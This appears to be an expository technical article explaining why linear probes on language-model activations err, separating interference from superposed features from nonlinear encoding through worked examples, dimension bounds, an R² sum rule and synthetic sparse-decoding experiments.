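# Why Linear Probes Err: Interference from Superposed Features or Nonlinear Encoding

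## What a linear probe measures and where its errors can come from

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry some property of the input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) recounts that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio tried this on image classifiers in 2016 and found that properties such as the presence of a cat became easier to extract in the deeper layers. Researchers have since probed language models for properties such as the sentiment of a review and the position of the pieces in a board game.

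When a linear probe misses a concept that the network clearly handles, there are two interesting explanations. The network may store the concept in a form that a weighted sum can read, but pack many other concepts into the same space, which adds noise. Or it may store the concept in a form that no weighted sum can recover. An experimenter has to rule out several more ordinary explanations before choosing between these two.

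### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of d numbers. In large models, d is in the thousands.

A feature is a property of the input, with a value z, that the network may represent. For example, if the feature is "Is this text a question?", z is 1 for a question and 0 for anything else. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, so it exists whether or not any network represents it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron". It uses the third, without much attachment to it. The definition matters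 below because measuring noise from "other features" requires deciding what counts as a feature.

To build the question probe, a researcher collects a few thousand texts, half of them questions, runs the network on each, and records the activation x at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a probe vector b of d weights, one for each entry of x. For a new text, the probe multiplies each entry of x by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs "question" if the sum, b·x, exceeds a threshold. It never multiplies one entry by another, squares an entry or looks anything up. Elhage and colleagues explain why this simplicity is useful: a neuron in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

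### Signal, interference and remainder

Suppose that the network stores its features linearly. Each feature then has a representation vector, a fixed direction that the feature adds to the activation in proportion to its value. With m features in all,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + r

where a₁ is the representation vector of "question", the other vectors belong to the other features, and r is whatever the sum leaves out. Usually only a few features, k of them, are active (have a value other than zero) in any one text. Applying the probe to both sides gives

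b·x = z₁(b·a₁) + { z₂(b·a₂) + … + zₘ(b·aₘ) } + b·r

The part with z₁ is the signal. The part in braces is interference, the contribution of features other than the one the researcher wants. The last part is the remainder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and practice, makes the same split but calls the parts signal, cross-talk and residual.

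Interference depends on the products b·a₂, b·a₃ and so on, which measure how far the probe vector for questions points along the representation vectors of the other features. It does not depend directly on whether the representation vectors are at right angles to one another. If the network stores no more features than it has dimensions, and no representation vector is a linear combination of the others, some probe vector cancels all interference exactly, even when the representation vectors overlap. If the representation vector for questions overlaps any of the others, this probe vector differs from it.

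In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions (m > d), along directions that are not orthogonal, so not every feature can have an interference-free probe. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks may store features this way because most features are rare and seldom interfere with each other, and they demonstrated superposition in small trained networks.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the network stores "question" along (1, 0), "in French" along (0.6, 0.8) and "contains code" along (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows the output of two candidate probe vectors for "question" on all eight combinations of these features.

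| Active features | Activation | Output of probe (1, 0) | Output of probe (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| question | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| French | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| code | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| question, French | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| question, code | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| French, code | (0, 1.6) | 0 | −1.2 |
| question, French, code | (1, 1.6) | 1 | −0.2 |

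With a threshold of 0.5, the probe (1, 0) makes two errors. It classifies a French statement as a question because positive interference from French raises the score to 0.6. It misses a question about code because negative interference from code lowers the score to 0.4. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) treats false positives, which active features can cause when the probed feature is inactive, separately from false negatives, which the other active features can cause when it is active.

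The probe (1, −0.75) cancels the French interference completely, but it doubles the interference from code, and both kinds of code question now score below an empty text. A better repair is to keep (1, 0) and lower the threshold to 0.3, which leaves only the French statement wrong. No linear probe does better. The four activations whose second entry is 0.8 have first entries of −0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6, and their correct answers are no, yes, no and yes. Along a straight line a weighted sum only rises or only falls, so a linear probe can switch its answer at most once across these four points, while the correct answers switch three times.

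Yet all eight activations differ, and a lookup table would recover every feature without error. So even when features are stored linearly and the activations contain all the information about them, there can be errors that no linear probe avoids. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses "non-linear superposition" for features in superposition that no linear decoder recovers to a chosen tolerance. The name can mislead, because the storage is linear and only the decoder has to be nonlinear.

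Crowding can also destroy information. Shi and colleagues place three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart. When one feature is active, a decoder recovers it exactly by taking the activation's dot product with each direction and setting negative results to zero. When all three are equally active, the vectors sum to zero, which is also the activation for an empty text, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

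If a French question has remainder r = (−0.1, 0.05), the probe (1, 0) outputs 1.5, which is 1 of signal plus 0.6 of interference minus 0.1 of remainder. The remainder is everything that the sum of fixed directions fails to capture, so it isn't necessarily noise. If the network encodes "question" in some other way, r will vary with the feature the probe is meant to detect.

### Three small examples of nonlinear encoding

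A feature has a nonlinear encoding when its effect on the activation is not the addition of one fixed direction scaled by its value.

A linear probe can err when a label is encoded as distance from zero. Suppose statements sit at 0 on some axis and questions sit at +1 or −1, half at each end. A threshold can catch the questions at only one end, so the best linear classifier gets 75% right on a balanced set. A linear regression explains none of the variance, because the two ends cancel. Squaring the coordinate recovers the label perfectly. Related encodings do occur in trained networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric, onion-like form.

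A model can also represent a value as a position on a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles inside the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If the days are idealised as seven equally spaced points and numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear regression for that number explains about 66% of the variance. It predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, because the two days are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. With the same representation, a linear probe can answer "is it Monday?" perfectly, because a straight line can separate one corner of a heptagon from the other six.

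Researchers disagree about whether to call a circle nonlinear. Engels and colleagues consider it linear in that it lies within a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), would reserve "linear" for representations in which features combine by addition and a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling. A circle can satisfy both conditions. Olah's definition is sensible for taking a network apart, but a linear probe computes only one weighted sum, so the stricter definition of one direction per feature is the relevant one here.

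In the remaining example, the truth of a statement pushes the activation along some direction v in affirmative statements ("Paris is in France") and along −v in negated ones ("Paris is not in Spain"). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will be right about those and wrong about nearly every negated one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports almost this result in small language models. An axis fitted on affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

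Trained networks only partly match the idealised reversal. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a two-dimensional subspace containing a general truth direction that does not change with negation and another that flips with it. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the general direction classifies negated statements with an AUC of 0.954. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the flipping direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, against about 0.1 for the general one, but that the general direction accounted for more by the middle layers.

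The truth example also shows that interference and nonlinear encoding are distinct hypotheses only relative to a list of features that the experimenter fixes in advance. Suppose we add a feature with the value +1 when a statement is true and affirmative or false and negated, and −1 otherwise. The activation is then a plain sum of fixed directions again, and the nonlinear encoding of truth has become linear storage of two features, one of which interferes with the probe for the other. Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". If experimenters can add features after seeing the errors, they can redescribe any nonlinear encoding as interference.

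### Errors with other causes

Too little training data is the easiest of the other causes to detect. When there are fewer training examples than entries in the activation vector, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, which is the idea behind control tasks. The resulting errors on new texts shrink as the researcher adds examples, while errors from interference or nonlinear encoding level off.

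Wrong labels limit a probe's measured accuracy. If annotators mislabel 4% of the test texts at random, a probe that tracked the true property perfectly would score only 96%.

A more misleading source of error is a label that is correct but is not the variable the network uses. The standard example is OthelloGPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which one could easily mistake for proof of nonlinear storage. Neel Nanda and colleagues then probed for "mine" against "yours", relative to the player to move, and reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. "Black" is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so its direction reverses with the turn, just as the truth direction reversed with negation.

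The correlations a probe relies on can change between training and test. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to activations of Gemma 3 27B as it processed factual and non-factual answers to yes/no questions. A few exchanges announcing that today is "opposite day" flipped the probe's output on held-out questions. The researchers suspected that the probe had found something closer to "the answer that is appropriate here", which normally coincides with the factual answer, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training set. After a replayed conversation about machine consciousness or chakras, the new probe's output still inverted on questions about that topic, but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. It is hard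 to tell whether the direction changed its meaning or kept its meaning while the network's own stored value moved away from the truth. In the second case, the probe reads the network correctly, and its output is an error only when compared with the facts.

Finally, the activations may not contain the information, in which case no decoder can recover it. An early layer may not have computed the feature yet, and the text up to the fifth word of a sentence often doesn't determine whether a question mark will follow. But a low linear score doesn't prove that the information is absent, as Shi and colleagues point out, because a nonlinear decoder may still recover it accurately.

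### Dividing up a measured error

Given a probe with a measured error, how much of that error belongs to each source? Let E be the error rate of the probe on test data. Let L be the error of the best possible linear probe for that same test distribution, fitted with unlimited examples, and G the error of the best decoder of any kind. Then

E = (E − L) + (L − G) + G

The difference E − L includes the effects of scarce training data and of correlations that changed. G includes errors from absent information, random labelling mistakes, and collisions such as the three vectors at 120°. L − G is the error that a weighted sum makes and a better decoder would avoid. It includes errors from interference, from nonlinear encoding, and from labels that don't match the network's variable. In the example with French and code, if all eight combinations are equally common, L is 1/8 and G is 0. In the distance-from-zero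 example, L is 1/4 and G is 0. Someone who had only those numbers could not tell which network stored its feature linearly. In practice it is even harder to tell, because experimenters can only estimate L and G, from finite data and with particular families of probe.

The cause of a probe's errors matters to anyone who uses the probe as a monitor, which takes little compute and checks a model's activations for signs of, say, a false statement. If interference causes the errors, false alarms will cluster in texts with particular other features, and a method that decodes those features jointly may remove them. If the encoding is nonlinear, more examples will not help the linear probe, but a more flexible probe will. If the correlations have changed, a more flexible probe fitted to the old data may fail in the same way, and the failure may be sudden. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a conversation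 on the "factual" side of a probe is not guaranteed to be reliable.

It also matters to anyone who claims that a network stores a concept as a direction, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers that used the term in 2025 alone, many of them as an assumption to justify linear tools. Garg and colleagues separate the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation says that the activation is a sum of feature values times representation vectors. Linear accessibility says that a linear probe can recover the values. The network with French and code has linear representation without linear accessibility. When days are stored on a circle, a linear probe can recover "is it Monday?" even though the day itself has no single direction. So a probe's success or failure does not show whether the network stores a concept along a direction. It also does not show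 whether the network uses the stored feature to produce its output. To show that, as Lee and colleagues insist, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

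## What mathematics predicts for each explanation

Even when a network stores every feature along its own direction, some features can be impossible for any linear probe to recover, as in the network with French and code. Researchers can calculate how often this should happen from the length of the activation d, the number of features m, the number active at once k, and the error they will tolerate. Nonlinear encoding has no comparable theory, because the term covers every way of storing a value except linear encoding. Garg and colleagues list the formal study of particular nonlinear encodings as future work.

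### Toy models of superposition

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network compressed a list of feature values into a shorter activation vector by adding up the representation vectors of the active features, then estimated the original values. To estimate a feature's value, it took the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's representation vector, added a constant called a bias, and replaced a negative result with zero. This last operation, a ReLU, was the only nonlinear step.

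Without the ReLU, the networks stored the d most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, they stored more features when the features were rarer. For example, with five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored the two most important features at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

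The ReLU removes negative interference, as it did for the three vectors 120° apart. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference by pushing it below zero before the ReLU, though this also shrinks real signals a little. Errors remain when several overlapping features are active together, which seldom happens when features are rare. A linear regression has no such filter, so it can score badly on a feature that the network recovers with little error.

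### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics older than these networks, studies how to recover a long list with few nonzero entries from a short summary. Garg and colleagues use it to ask how large d must be for a decoder to recover all m features, each to within an error ε, from every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1.

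Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that a nonlinear decoder can exactly recover k active features out of m if the number of dimensions is some constant times k log(m/k). For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples those a linear probe needs.

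The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each of the m features gets a vector whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d at random, which serves as both its representation vector and its probe vector. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, and the chance that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Because this chance shrinks exponentially in d, a moderate d can keep the dot products of all pairs below μ, even for a huge number of vectors. If μ is ε/k, then k active features contribute less than ε of interference in total, even if all their contributions have the same sign.

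Proving that linear probes cannot do much better is harder, because probe vectors and representation vectors may differ. The products of probe vectors with representation vectors form a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries are signals and must be close to 1, and the other entries are interference. Since every vector has only d entries, the table has rank at most d, which means that all its rows are weighted sums of at most d of them. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k in absolute value. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to receive interference this large from 2k different features. For at least k of them, the interference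 has the same sign. If those k features are active and the probed feature is not, the probe's output is wrong by more than ε.

The lower bound assumes that k is small relative to m. With 100,000 features and ε = 1/2, this condition holds up to k = 17. Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for yes/no features, where the output only has to land on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and then applying a monotonic function such as a ReLU doesn't remove the bound, because this never reverses the order of two outputs.

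Garg and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which representation vectors overlap without interference. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors, add one large fixed vector to all the representation vectors, and add a different large vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to all the probe vectors. All the representation vectors then point in almost the same direction, and each is almost at right angles to its own probe vector. Linear probes still recover every feature, because the added vectors contribute almost nothing to the dot products between probe and representation vectors. This can't happen if all the vectors have length close to 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same point using changes of coordinates in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. An invertible linear change of coordinates can alter the angle between two directions, but a probe vector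 transformed to match gives exactly the same output.

### The worst input and a typical input

The k² requirement covers every possible input, including the worst case. A test set contains mostly ordinary inputs, so a probe may need far fewer dimensions to achieve a low error rate on it.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, from September 2026, fixes one set of k active features and then draws the representation vectors at random, using each as its own probe vector. The chance that interference exceeds ε for at least one of the m probes is at most 2m·exp(−dε²/2k). A dimension of d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) is enough to keep that chance at most δ. This is of order k log m, so it grows linearly with k rather than quadratically.

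The table applies these formulas to 100,000 features with ε = 1/2. The number for sparse decoding omits a constant that the classical theorem does not specify.

| Guarantee | Sufficient d, k = 10 | Sufficient d, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, all inputs | 18,400 | 1,840,000 |
| Linear probes, one fixed set of active features, 99% probability | 1,340 | 13,400 |
| Sparse decoding, all inputs | 92 × constant | 690 × constant |

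With k = 100, the guarantee for all inputs is useless because it requires 1.84 million dimensions, while 100,000 would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

The two linear guarantees differ because of how interference adds up. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016, with either sign. If 100 random features are active, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically √100 × 0.016 = 0.16. If someone instead chooses the input to fool one probe, activating the 100 features out of 100,000 that overlap it most in the positive direction, the overlaps average about 0.053 and the interference is about 5.3, more than five times the signal. With k active features in d dimensions, typical interference grows with √k and worst-case interference grows with k. Since each overlap shrinks as 1/√d,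 keeping the total below a fixed tolerance requires d proportional to k in a typical case and to k² in the worst case.

The typical case is the relevant one for explaining errors on a test set, but the worst case is at least worth worrying about when a monitor reads text written by someone trying to evade it.

The typical-case result rests on a strong assumption that which features are active is unrelated to how their directions overlap. Training can violate this assumption in two ways. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues often gave orthogonal directions to features that occur together, which leaves less interference than chance would. Features such as "Christmas" and "December" may instead have similar directions, which helps a decoder on ordinary text but could hurt it on a text about Christmas in July. The paper itself calls the connection between its theory and the mechanics of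 language models speculative.

### A sum rule for linear probes

If features are stored linearly, we can calculate how well the best linear probes do on average without knowing any of the directions. We measure this by R², the share of a feature's variance that a linear regression on the activation explains. The calculation assumes that no two features are correlated, that the activation is exactly a sum of feature values times representation vectors, and that no entry of the activation is redundant.

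Replace the d entries of the activation by d weighted sums of them, u₁ to u_d, chosen so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. A linear probe loses nothing by this, since it can undo the replacement with its own weights. Because the u's are uncorrelated, the R² of the best linear probe for feature z₁ is

corr(z₁, u₁)² + corr(z₁, u₂)² + … + corr(z₁, u_d)²

and the same holds for every other feature. Now add up the R² values of all m features, but collect the terms by u instead of by feature. The terms that contain u₁ are

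corr(z₁, u₁)² + corr(z₂, u₁)² + … + corr(z_m, u₁)²

Because the features are uncorrelated, this is the share of u₁'s variance that the features together explain. Under linear storage, u₁ is a weighted sum of features, so the share is 1. The same is true for each of the d u's, so the R² values sum to d and their mean is d/m.

If question, French and code are independent and equally common, the best linear probes for them in the network that stores all three in two dimensions have R² values of 0.58, 0.71 and 0.71. These add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give an equivalent limit for m features of equal variance stored in d dimensions. Any linear readout of all m features has a total squared error of at least (m − d) times that variance.

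When features are correlated, the sum of squared correlations is no longer a share of the variance of u₁, because the features explain some of the same variance and the sum counts it more than once. Suppose two features have correlation 0.8 and the network has one dimension. If the network stores their sum, the best linear probe for each feature has an R² of 0.9, which totals 1.8. If it stores their difference, each probe has an R² of 0.1, which totals 0.2. The rule for uncorrelated features would give a total of 1 in both cases. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes the favourable arrangement as constructive interference, in which the contributions of other features reinforce the signal. When the features vary along no more than d independent combinations, the reinforcement can be complete, however many features there are. When features are rare and only weakly correlated,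 interference behaves like noise again.

Even without linear storage, the R² values of the uncorrelated features on any list sum to at most d, because those features can explain at most all of the variance of u₁. If storage is linear, the sum over the complete list is exactly d. If the encoding is nonlinear, the sum is generally less than d, because part of the activation varies in a way that no weighted sum of features reproduces. Comparing the sum with d would distinguish the two explanations if we had the complete list of a language model's features, but nobody has one, and an incomplete list also gives a sum below d.

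### A worked example

Suppose a network stores m = 100,000 independent yes/no features along random unit vectors in an activation with d = 4,096 dimensions. Each feature is active in one text out of a thousand, so about k = 100 are active at once. These numbers are invented but not unreasonable.

By the sum rule, the mean R² of the best linear probes is 4,096/100,000, or about 0.04. A researcher who saw only that number would probably conclude that the network does not store these features linearly.

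The simplest probe uses the feature's own representation vector as its probe vector. Its signal is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not. The interference has a variance of about k/d = 0.024, so its standard deviation is about 0.16. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) has a variance formula for a toy model that gives a standard deviation of 0.153, slightly lower because it corresponds to directions spread as evenly as possible. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so if the interference is roughly Gaussian, the probe errs on about 0.07% of inputs.

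This is less impressive than it sounds because the feature is rare. Per million texts, the probe flags about 999 of the 1,000 in which the feature is active and about 690 in which it isn't. Its precision, the fraction of flagged texts in which the feature is active, is therefore only about 59%. A probe that always answered "no" would err on 0.1% of texts, not much more than this probe's 0.07%.

Much of this weakness comes from the threshold rather than the direction. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.67 loses roughly 2% of the true cases but removes nearly all the false alarms, which brings precision to about 99%.

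With d = 1,024 and everything else unchanged, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.31, and the midpoint threshold gives the wrong answer on about 5.5% of inputs. Even the best threshold is then barely more accurate than always answering "no". The table's results are for the simple probe, except the mean R², which is for the best linear probes.

| Measure | d = 4,096 | d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
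| Mean R², natural frequency | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| R² on a test set with half positives | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| AUC | above 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| Error rate, threshold 0.5 | 0.07% | 5.5% |
| Precision, threshold 0.5 | 59% | 1.7% |
| Error rate, best threshold | 0.003% | 0.08% |

The same error can look large or small depending on the metric. In the wider network, interference leaves 96% of the variance of a typical feature unexplained, yet it almost never makes the probe rank a text without the feature above a text with it. R² is low at the natural frequency because a feature that is active once in a thousand texts has a variance of only 0.001, against 0.024 for interference. On a test set in which half the texts are positive, the variance of the feature rises to 0.25, which raises R² to 0.91. Comparing an R² from one paper with an accuracy from another therefore doesn't show which network has more interference.

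### Why a gap between linear and nonlinear probes is ambiguous

A nonlinear probe can outperform a linear probe on the same activations by removing interference, so a better score does not prove that the encoding is nonlinear.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, a one-dimensional network that stores two independent yes/no features in opposite directions. The activation is x = z₁ − z₂, so the storage is linear by construction. The best linear regression for either feature has an R² of 1/2, no matter how rare the features are. A decoder that applies a ReLU to x returns the right value of z₁ unless both features are active. If each feature is active with probability p, this decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1−p), which is 0.999 for features active once in a thousand texts. The gap in R² between the linear and nonlinear decoders is therefore about 0.5.

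This gap disappears if we measure classification accuracy instead. A linear classifier that answers yes when x exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when both features are active, which happens once in a million texts. The ReLU corrected the size of the output but did not change the ranking of the texts. In the network with French and code, however, the gap is 12.5 percentage points in accuracy, and no threshold or ReLU on a single weighted sum removes it.

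Sparse decoding closes such gaps by accounting for the whole activation at once. Basis pursuit, the method behind the k log(m/k) result, finds the feature values that reproduce the observed activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. For a French statement, the activation in that network is (0.6, 0.8). A value of 1 for "French" reproduces it with a sum of 1, while values of 1.2 for "question" and 1 for "code" reproduce it with a sum of 2.2. Basis pursuit therefore chooses "French" alone and correctly sets "question" to zero, whereas the probe (1, 0) gives 0.6.

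Basis pursuit does not always recover the correct features. A question about code has activation (0.4, 0.8), which basis pursuit decomposes into five-sixths French and one-sixth code, because those coefficients have a total size of 1 and the correct ones have a total size of 2. Two dimensions are too few for it to reliably recover two active features out of three. A lookup table succeeds here only because it also uses the fact that every value is 0 or 1.

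Basis pursuit requires all the representation vectors, which a small neural network trained as a probe on labels for a single feature is not given. In the example with 100,000 features, the network would have to infer from a few thousand labelled texts which other features were active in each text and how much each feature contributed. It may well fail, and then there is no gap even though interference causes all the errors. A standard sparse autoencoder is also limited, because it computes one weighted sum per feature and then applies a monotonic function. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* suggests that this may be why sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of features in Barin-Pacela et al. (2026).

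Nonlinear encoding doesn't guarantee a gap either. Squaring one coordinate was enough to read the distance-from-zero code, but a network could in principle store its k largest feature values together with their index numbers, which takes only order k dimensions. A slight error in an index number then gives an entirely different feature, so such a code would be very hard for a probe trained by gradient descent to learn. It would be hard for a network to learn too, which gives some reason to expect such encodings to be uncommon.

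### Why the feature list has to come first

In the truth example, adding one feature to the list made a nonlinear encoding linear. This is always possible with yes/no features, and there is a formula for doing it.

Let z₁ and z₂ be two yes/no features, and write x(1,0) for the activation when only z₁ is active, and so on. Whatever the encoding, the activation equals

x = x(0,0) + z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + z₁z₂c₁₂

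where c₁ = x(1,0) − x(0,0), c₂ = x(0,1) − x(0,0), and c₁₂ = x(1,1) − x(1,0) − x(0,1) + x(0,0). The product z₁z₂ is 1 only when both features are active, so it is a yes/no feature in its own right, the conjunction of the two. Once the list includes it, every possible encoding of z₁ and z₂ is a constant plus a sum of fixed directions. With more features the formula needs conjunctions of three, four and more, and it remains exact.

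For the truth direction that reverses with negation, let z₁ indicate that a statement is true and z₂ that it is negated. The formula gives a constant of −v, then adds 2v if the statement is true, 2v if it is negated, and a further −4v if it is both.

Yao and colleagues make a broader version of the argument for fixing the feature list in advance. They view the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims, and say a researcher has to state which mathematical object represents the feature, how the analysis obtains it, and what they conclude about it. Once the feature list is fixed, an experimenter can measure c₁₂ directly and check whether it is zero.

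Conjunctions also add interference, which gives some reason not to add them freely. An input with 100 active features has 4,950 active pairs. If every pair had its own direction of length 1, k would be 5,050. In 4,096 dimensions the interference would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is larger than the signal, and linear probes would be close to useless. A network can therefore store a few conjunctions but not all of them. If a researcher has to invent a new conjunction for every batch of unexplained errors, the account soon predicts far more interference than the probes show.

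### Wider layers

Interference should shrink in a wider layer, since its variance is k/d. In the worked example, quadrupling d reduced the midpoint error from 5.5% to 0.07%. But with the distance-from-zero code, the best linear classifier's error stays at 25% however many other dimensions the layer has. So comparing networks of different widths would seem to distinguish the two explanations.

The comparison isolates the effect of width only if the wider network stores the same features as the narrow one. A network with twice the width may store twice as many. In a toy model with a large surplus of equally important features, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. If each feature is active with the same probability as before, the number of active features k doubles along with the total m. Then k/d and d/m do not change, and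 interference does not fall. An error that persists in a wider network is therefore poor evidence of nonlinear encoding. An error that falls sharply is better evidence of interference, although the wider network might also have learned the feature better or encoded it differently.

| Source of error | Linear-nonlinear gap | Dependence on co-active features | Wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Anywhere from zero to large, depending on whether the nonlinear probe can work out the other active features | Each active feature shifts the output by a fixed amount, with false alarms from positive overlap and misses from negative overlap | Error falls if m and k stay the same; may not fall if the network stores more features |
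| Nonlinear encoding | Positive if the nonlinear probe can fit the encoding, otherwise near zero | None if the feature is encoded on its own; if another feature changes the encoding, errors follow that feature | No fall unless the encoding changes |
| Label differs from the network's variable | Positive if the nonlinear probe can combine the variables that the network does store | Errors follow the missing variable, such as whose turn it is | No fall expected |
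| Too little training data | Unstable, and negative if the nonlinear probe overfits more | No stable pattern; errors move when the researcher refits on new examples | Error may rise, because the probe has more weights to fit |
| Correlations changed after training | Either sign | Errors follow whatever the probe used as a stand-in for the label | No clear prediction |
| Information absent from the activation | Zero | Errors cluster where the text leaves the answer open | Error falls only if the wider network computes the feature |
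| Random labelling mistakes | Zero | None | No change |

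## Experiments in which the encoding is known

Explanations of a probe's errors are hard to check in a language model because nobody can look up how the model stores a concept. Checking is easier when a researcher generates the activations, or when someone has trained a small network and disclosed something about its encoding.

### Interference alone

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, generated activations from linearly stored features, so nonlinear encoding cannot cause any of a probe's errors on them. For each activation, they picked at most k of m features, gave each a random value between 0 and 1, and set the rest to 0. They then multiplied each feature's value by its representation vector, whose entries they had drawn at random, and summed the results without adding anything else. The activation has fewer dimensions than there are features. The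 probe has to decide whether feature 1's value is above one half.

In the training inputs, feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list, although any feature can appear when feature 1 is absent. In the test inputs, feature 1 is always active, and the other active features come from the second half. The training inputs therefore include every feature but none of the test combinations.

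An example with three features in two dimensions, at most two of them active, shows why this hurts a linear probe. Barin-Pacela and colleagues solve this case for a range of angles. At 120°, which gives simple numbers, the representation vectors can be a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The training inputs contain either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. The probe vector (1, 0.58) with a threshold of 1 detects feature 1 perfectly on these inputs, because it outputs 2z₁ for the first pair and −z₃ for the second.

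On the test inputs, which contain features 1 and 3 together, the same probe outputs 2z₁ − z₃. It cancels the interference from feature 2 but not the interference from feature 3, which is always negative. It therefore misses every input in which z₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.5 + z₃/2. These misses are its only errors and make up a quarter of the test inputs, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. With other angles, the formula gives accuracies from barely above 50% to almost 100%.

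In the space of feature values, the correct boundary between "yes" and "no" is the plane z₁ = 0.5. In the activation space, it has two arms that start at (1, 0). One runs along a₂ and contains the borderline inputs with feature 2, and the other runs along a₃ and contains those with feature 3. The probe's boundary follows one arm and continues it in a straight line. An exact nonlinear decoder for z₁ adds 0.58 times the absolute value of the second entry to the first entry, halves the result, and replaces a negative answer with zero. With more features, each combination of features contributes its own flat piece, and the boundary can bend in many places.

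If the label were feature 2 instead, the probe would already do badly in training, because feature 2 appears there with both of its companions. In the error decomposition E = (E − L) + (L − G) + G, the same interference can fall in either of the first two terms, depending on the test set. A linear probe refitted to inputs with features 1 and 3 would be perfect, so on that test set the whole error belongs to E − L, as do errors from changed correlations. On a test set that mixes both companions of feature 1, no linear probe is perfect, and part of the error falls in L − G.

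### Sparse decoding with the true directions

To decode all the features jointly, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm that Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009. FISTA takes an activation x and a dictionary, which here is the list of representation vectors, and finds the coefficients h₁ to hₘ that minimise

½‖x − (h₁a₁ + … + hₘaₘ)‖² + λ(|h₁| + … + |hₘ|)

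The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part makes active features costly, and λ sets the price. Basis pursuit insists on an exact reconstruction, while this version accepts a small error in exchange for fewer or smaller coefficients. The procedure is:

1. Set every coefficient to zero.
2. Multiply the coefficients by their representation vectors, add up the results, and subtract the sum from the activation to get the leftover.
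3. Take the dot product of the leftover with each representation vector, and add a fixed fraction η of it to that feature's coefficient.
4. Move every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.
5. Push the coefficients a little further in the direction in which they have just moved, and return to step 2.

Step 5 makes FISTA faster than its predecessor, ISTA. The fraction η must be small enough for the process to converge, and 100 to 300 rounds are typical. FISTA needs no training, since the dictionary and λ determine the whole procedure.

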